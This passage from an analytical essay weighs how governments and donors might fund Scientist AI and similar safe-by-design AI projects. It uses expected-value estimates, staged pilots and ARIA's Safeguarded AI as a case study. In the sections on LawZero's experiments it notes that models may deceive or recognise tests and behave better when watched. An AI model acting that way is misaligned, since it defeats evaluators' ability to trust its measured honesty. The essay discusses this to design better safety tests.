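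An article in Lawfare concedes that the 10% estimate many experts give is only a best guess, but argues that policymakers have no reason to ignore it. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, by the legal scholar Farber (2022), makes a similar point about cost-benefit analysis in general. If officials leave out a catastrophe because they can't quantify its probability, they in effect treat it as zero, which can seriously distort the result.

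Analysts can also express doubt without choosing a single number, as Lohn (2026) recommends in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. A summary by his employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a six-sided die with one side showing a star, two blank sides and three hidden ones. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six, if all the hidden sides are blank, and four in six, if they all have stars. A range like this reflects the uncertainty better than a single guess, but it may not settle a decision. In the worked example, the chance that a billion dollars prevents extinction ranges from one in 540,000 to one in 2,200. Scientist AI beats bed nets if that chance is above one in 40,000, which is inside the range.

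Narayanan and Kapoor have since concentrated on gathering evidence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they gave no probabilities for their own view of the future, but they made predictions that events could prove wrong and called for governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal. The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong to classify some dangers as "speculative risk" and then give that category low priority. The two sides later wrote a joint article about where they agree, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

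By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were taking one of the more speculative ideas, that AI could automate AI research, seriously enough to test it. With Rishi Bommasani, they announced a nonprofit that will measure whether AI can do this, partly to get early warning of the effects. In the first results Kapoor and colleagues describe, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. The project fits the 2024 essay's support for forecasting measurable milestones. If the tests are good, they should narrow the disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive, though they won't show how likely it is to escape human control.

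### The record of ambitious research agencies

The chance that Scientist AI works may be easier to estimate than the chance of extinction, because governments have funded many ambitious research projects before. The best-known US agencies that do this are DARPA, which funds high-risk military research, and ARPA-E, which funds high-risk energy research.

A 2017 review of ARPA-E by the US National Academies found that about half of its projects had led to journal articles and about a quarter had attracted further funding, but it was too early to tell whether any would transform the energy industry. DARPA does not appear to have published a comparable success rate. It is known mainly for a few successes, such as the computer network that grew into the internet, and anyone who estimates its success rate from those repeats the mistake of ignoring the failures.

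LawZero has already succeeded by ARPA-E's funding measure, because it has attracted government money on top of its early donations. That is very little evidence that its predictor will be honest. It would be fairest to compare LawZero with projects that reached their full technical goal, but an energy project can usually test whether it has done so. Engineers can charge and discharge a new battery a thousand times, but nobody can safely run a thousand trials of a superintelligent AI. A better battery is still useful if it arrives ten years late, while a safe AI design might not be. An agency that funds hundreds of projects can also do well if a handful succeed, whereas LawZero relies on one idea.

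These differences mostly suggest that Scientist AI is less likely to succeed than an energy project is to attract more money, so a quarter looks like an upper bound. If one in ten of the projects with further funding eventually meets its most ambitious goal, which is a guess, the base rate is 2.5%. A donor who weighted that figure equally with the 10% from the technical conditions, averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale, would get about 5%. That would double the cost per life in the base example to about $560.

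### When estimates are too low

Breaking a project into stages can also make it look less likely to succeed than it is. Someone in 1961 who divided a Moon landing into ten stages and, to seem cautious, gave each an even chance would have put the overall chance at about one in 1,000. If the true chance of each stage, once the earlier ones had succeeded, was 80%, the overall chance was about 11%. People easily make this mistake because they picture each stage as it looks today. A team that has completed nine difficult stages has shown that it is good at solving such problems and has probably attracted more money and better staff.

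A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same benefit, which makes the estimate too low and can offset the overestimate from forgotten steps. Scientist AI could fail as a product and still help if companies copied its way of labelling data or its tests for honesty. If three extra routes each had an independent 3% chance of delivering the full benefit, they would raise the overall chance of success from 10%, for the design alone, to about 18%. But most such routes would deliver only part of the benefit.

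Critics of high estimates sometimes go too far by replacing an average with a typical value. Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that averages are misleading when a forecast multiplies several very uncertain probabilities, because a few extreme possibilities dominate them. Bates's best estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe is about 1.6%, with the true risk more likely than not to be below 3%. These figures are useful for describing the most likely situation, but the expected number of deaths depends on the average risk. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the middle value on a logarithmic scale is 1%, while the average is about 5%. A donor who used the 1% would undervalue prevention by a factor of about five.

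Funders who decline to estimate the odds still have to decide where the money goes, and that decision implies an estimate. A funder who cares only about saving lives, and who spends a billion dollars on bed nets instead of Scientist AI, is acting as if the programme has less than a one-in-40,000 chance of preventing extinction, while one who chooses Scientist AI is acting as if the chance is higher. Either could be right, but if they write down the probabilities behind their choice, other people can see which step they disagree with.

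## Funding in stages and what each test is worth

A funder who can't tell whether Scientist AI has a 3% or a 10% chance of working can pay for a small test first, then decide whether to spend billions after seeing the result. This gives them an option to stop, meaning the right to abandon the programme without paying for the rest.

The value of information is how much better a funder can expect to do by seeing a test's result before deciding. If the funder would make the same decision whatever the result, that value is zero and the money spent on the test is wasted.

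### A worked decision tree

As an illustration, suppose a design has a 5% chance of working, full development costs US$3 billion, and a US$0.3 billion pilot passes 80% of designs that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't.

Out of 1,000 such designs, 50 would work, and 40 of those would pass the pilot. Of the 950 that don't work, 190 would also pass. Of the 230 that pass, 40 work, so passing raises the chance that a design works from 5% to about 17%. Failing lowers it to 1.3%.

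A funder who continues only after a pass spends an average of 0.3 + 0.23 × 3 = US$0.99 billion for a 4% chance of a working design. Paying for everything at the start costs US$3 billion for a 5% chance. Staging therefore cuts the chance of success by a fifth and the average cost by two-thirds.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a working design is worth. The table shows the expected gain after costs, in billions of US dollars.

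| Value of a working design | Pay for everything | Pilot first, stop if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| 60 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 180 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 300 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

If a working design is worth less than about US$25 billion, even the pilot isn't worth funding. If it is worth more than about US$201 billion, the funder should skip the pilot and fund everything, because wrongly rejecting a good design one time in five costs more than the pilot saves. The pilot's information is most valuable when a working design is worth US$60 billion, the point at which a funder without a pilot would be indifferent between funding everything and funding nothing.

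With the base example's figures for timing, use, share of risk removed and baseline risk, a design that works saves 36 million lives in expectation. A donor who could save a life for $5,000 with bed nets should value such a design at US$180 billion, and that value slightly favours the pilot. If each of those four figures is a third as large, the value falls to about US$2.2 billion, and the donor should buy bed nets. Canada, counting only its own citizens and valuing each life at $7 million, would value a working design at more than US$1 trillion and should apparently skip the pilot.

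That result assumes that Canada has US$3 billion to spend and no other design to spend it on. If the budget is limited and several designs are promising, the funder should compare their chances of success per dollar. A billion dollars adds about 4 percentage points to that chance with staging and 1.7 without it.

### The experiments LawZero plans

LawZero's plan has a similar structure. The roughly US$250 million it has raised or been promised is close to the cost of the pilot in the example, and Bengio hopes the results will persuade others to pay the billions.

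He described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models of under 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same underlying data.

In the other, LawZero would take a larger existing model, preferably one that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training with the new objective and data. Researchers would measure deception and ability during fine-tuning. Bengio hopes that deception will keep falling while ability holds steady.

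The small models would test the method the theorem describes. The fine-tuned models would be much more capable, but the theorem's guarantee wouldn't cover them.

Using both tests is better than repeating either one, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose a second pilot, with the same price and accuracy as the first, tests only designs that passed the first. If the two pilots' errors are independent, a design that passes both has a 46% chance of working. The whole programme then costs US$0.58 billion on average and has a 3.2% chance of success. But neither of LawZero's experiments involves a large model trained from scratch, so both could miss a fault that appears only in such a model.

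### Results that would count against the design

Bengio and colleagues say that experiments must check some of their assumptions, and they outline a way to refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. These checks and LawZero's plan suggest several results that should make a funder less willing to continue.

| Result | What it would undermine |
|---|---|
| Small models trained from scratch are no more honest than ordinary ones | The claim that the labels and the objective produce honesty |
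| Answers about whether "X is true" follow popular opinion even when the evidence points the other way | The claim that the phrase keeps its meaning outside mathematics and measurement |
| Overconfident errors stay as common with more training | The hope that affordable training gets close enough to the posterior |
| Deception falls only when ability falls too | The claim that honesty doesn't cost capability |
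| Many dangerous predictors turn up among those with similar losses | The claim that R_shell is small |

Researchers could test for the second result with cases in which most experts were wrong. For example, doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, until studies showed that bacteria cause most of them. Researchers could train a small model on the older medical writing and the biopsy and treatment data that later changed doctors' minds. If the model still gave a bacterial cause a very low probability, it would probably have learned to report what doctors believed.

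Bengio and colleagues suggest deciding where to search for dangerous predictors by training the network many times from different random starting points and seeing which losses are most common.

A failed experiment might rule out only one version of the design. The labelling method is unfinished, so LawZero could reasonably blame a bad result on poor labels and try again. If a design that doesn't work has a 20% chance of passing each time and gets three independent attempts, it passes at least once 49% of the time. A pass would then raise the chance that the design works from 5% to only about 10%. The funder should therefore agree on the pass mark and the number of attempts before testing begins.

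### Why a pass may mean little

A small model may be honest only because it can't plan a long deception, so passing a test for such deception doesn't show that the same training would prevent it in a more capable model. If 60% of the designs that don't work passed the pilot in the example, a pass would raise the chance of success from 5% to only 6.6%. The average cost would rise to US$2.1 billion, which is most of the cost without a pilot.

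Larger models have the opposite problem, because they may recognise a test and behave better during it. If measured deception falls as fine-tuning continues, the model may have become either more honest or better at spotting tests. Experiments that give the model no sign that anyone is watching would help distinguish these explanations, but they are hard to design for a very capable model.

Measuring ability is difficult too, because LawZero saw benchmark scores drop in most models after any fine-tuning. One solution is to fine-tune a second copy of the model on ordinary text for the same length of time. If the original model scores 70, the ordinary copy 64 and the Scientist AI version 63, the new method accounts for only one point of the seven-point drop. Questions written after the original model's release would also help, because its developers couldn't have trained it on them.

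Better tests may be a good use of a small private grant. Suppose spending US$10 million on independent testers lowers the share of bad designs that pass from 20% to 15%, without rejecting any more good ones. That would save later funders about US$140 million in expectation. LawZero also has reason to welcome outside testers, because it wants the results to persuade companies that have no stake in its success.

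### How ARIA's programme changed course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has developed a different safe-by-design approach in stages. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

The programme's original goal was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would help people build a mathematical model of something like a power grid. Another AI system could control the grid only if there was a proof that its risk of causing harm was below a set limit. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) divided the work into three parts, each meant to challenge a particular doubt.

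| Part | Doubt it was meant to challenge | Planned funding | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models and checking proofs | Nobody can formally specify real-world safety | £14.2m for software, plus separate work on theory | ARIA expanded it |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification won't be competitive | £1m for proposals, then £18m for one organisation | ARIA cancelled it before awarding the £18m |
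| Applications | Nobody will use such systems | £5.4m, then £8.4m | ARIA dropped the second phase and turned to cybersecurity |

ARIA's software grants let it stop a project partway through. Its call for teams to build the programme's underlying software, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), set a "go/no-go" decision 12 months into projects lasting 27 or 30 months. By then, each team had to show that it could work out what the programme's mathematicians needed. ARIA would then continue the project, change its direction, or close it if there was no workable way forward.

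The machine-learning part had a cheaper first stage. ARIA (2025) offered £1 million to up to five teams, which had three and a half months to write full proposals for the £18 million award. ARIA's call for those proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required at least £3.6 million in commitments from other funders. Applicants also had to measure how well existing tools performed and predict how much general AI progress alone would improve the results. LawZero's funders could usefully ask for the same prediction, because ordinary models may become more honest while Scientist AI is still in development.

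Applications closed on 1 October 2025, and by late November ARIA had cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

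Nora Ammann later succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she says the £18 million went to the tools instead. She adds a second reason for the change of course, that countries had become less likely to agree in time to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with software with proofs of its security.

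The applications part changed for a related reason. Nine teams had received first-phase funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A safe way to use AI protects people much less if anyone can get the same abilities without the safeguards.

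ARIA changed course because of events outside the programme, not because one of its own tests failed. It never ran the main machine-learning stage, so whether provably safe AI can compete remains untested. But by spending at most £1 million on proposals, it kept £18 million free for something it came to consider more useful. LawZero's funders may also need to be able to redirect their money. The case for spending billions could weaken even if all of LawZero's experiments succeed, for instance because ordinary models become honest enough to make the guardrail unnecessary.

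### Grants that are hard to end

ARIA could easily cancel the £18 million award because no organisation had yet received it. It let all the first-phase application projects run to their scheduled end, even though it had dropped the phase meant to follow. That may be sensible for small grants, but a funder that always lets existing work continue has no real option to stop.

Stopping LawZero's public funding could be much harder, because ministers expect it to bring jobs and national independence. A minister who ended the funding after a failed test would have to defend the lost jobs as well as the original decision to fund LawZero. Neither the governments nor LawZero appears to have published criteria for stopping.

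In the decision tree, a funder who continues after half of all failed pilots spends an average of US$2.1 billion for a 4.5% chance of success. One who always continues spends US$3.3 billion for a 5% chance, which is worse than having no pilot. Publishing the pass mark in advance and giving the decision to an independent panel would make it easier to stop. ARIA makes smaller commitments in its current cybersecurity call. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and *Safeguarded AI* warns applicants that ARIA may fund nobody in a given quarterly round.

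When deciding whether to stop, a funder should ignore the money already spent and continue if the chance of success, multiplied by the value of a working design, is greater than the remaining cost. If a working design is worth US$60 billion and US$3 billion of work remains, the chance must be above 5%. If only US$0.5 billion remains, a chance above about 0.8% is enough. A funder can therefore be right to finish a nearly complete project that would not be worth starting from scratch.

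### When time is short

Staging also takes time. Dalrymple published his plan in early 2024, and the main machine-learning research was not due to start until the beginning of 2026. ARIA cancelled that part almost two years after the plan was published, before any of the research had taken place. Bengio expects the engineering needed for a convincing demonstration of Scientist AI to take a year or two.

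In the race model, if the danger takes an average of three years to arrive, a one-year delay lowers the design's chance of being ready first by 28%. Staging is still the better choice in that case, because it buys about 2.4 times as much chance of success per dollar. It stops being better if it adds more than 2.7 years of delay, or more than 1.3 years if the danger takes an average of 1.5 years to arrive. Someone who accepts the shortest forecasts might therefore have good reason to skip a slow pilot.

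Funders can shorten the delay by starting the slowest preparations during the pilot. Suppose they spend US$0.5 billion of the full development cost on computers and recruitment before the results are in, and all of it is wasted if the pilot fails. The average cost of the staged programme rises from US$0.99 billion to about US$1.4 billion, still less than half the cost of funding everything at the start. LawZero's fine-tuned models could also serve as early guardrails while funders decide whether to pay for the rest.
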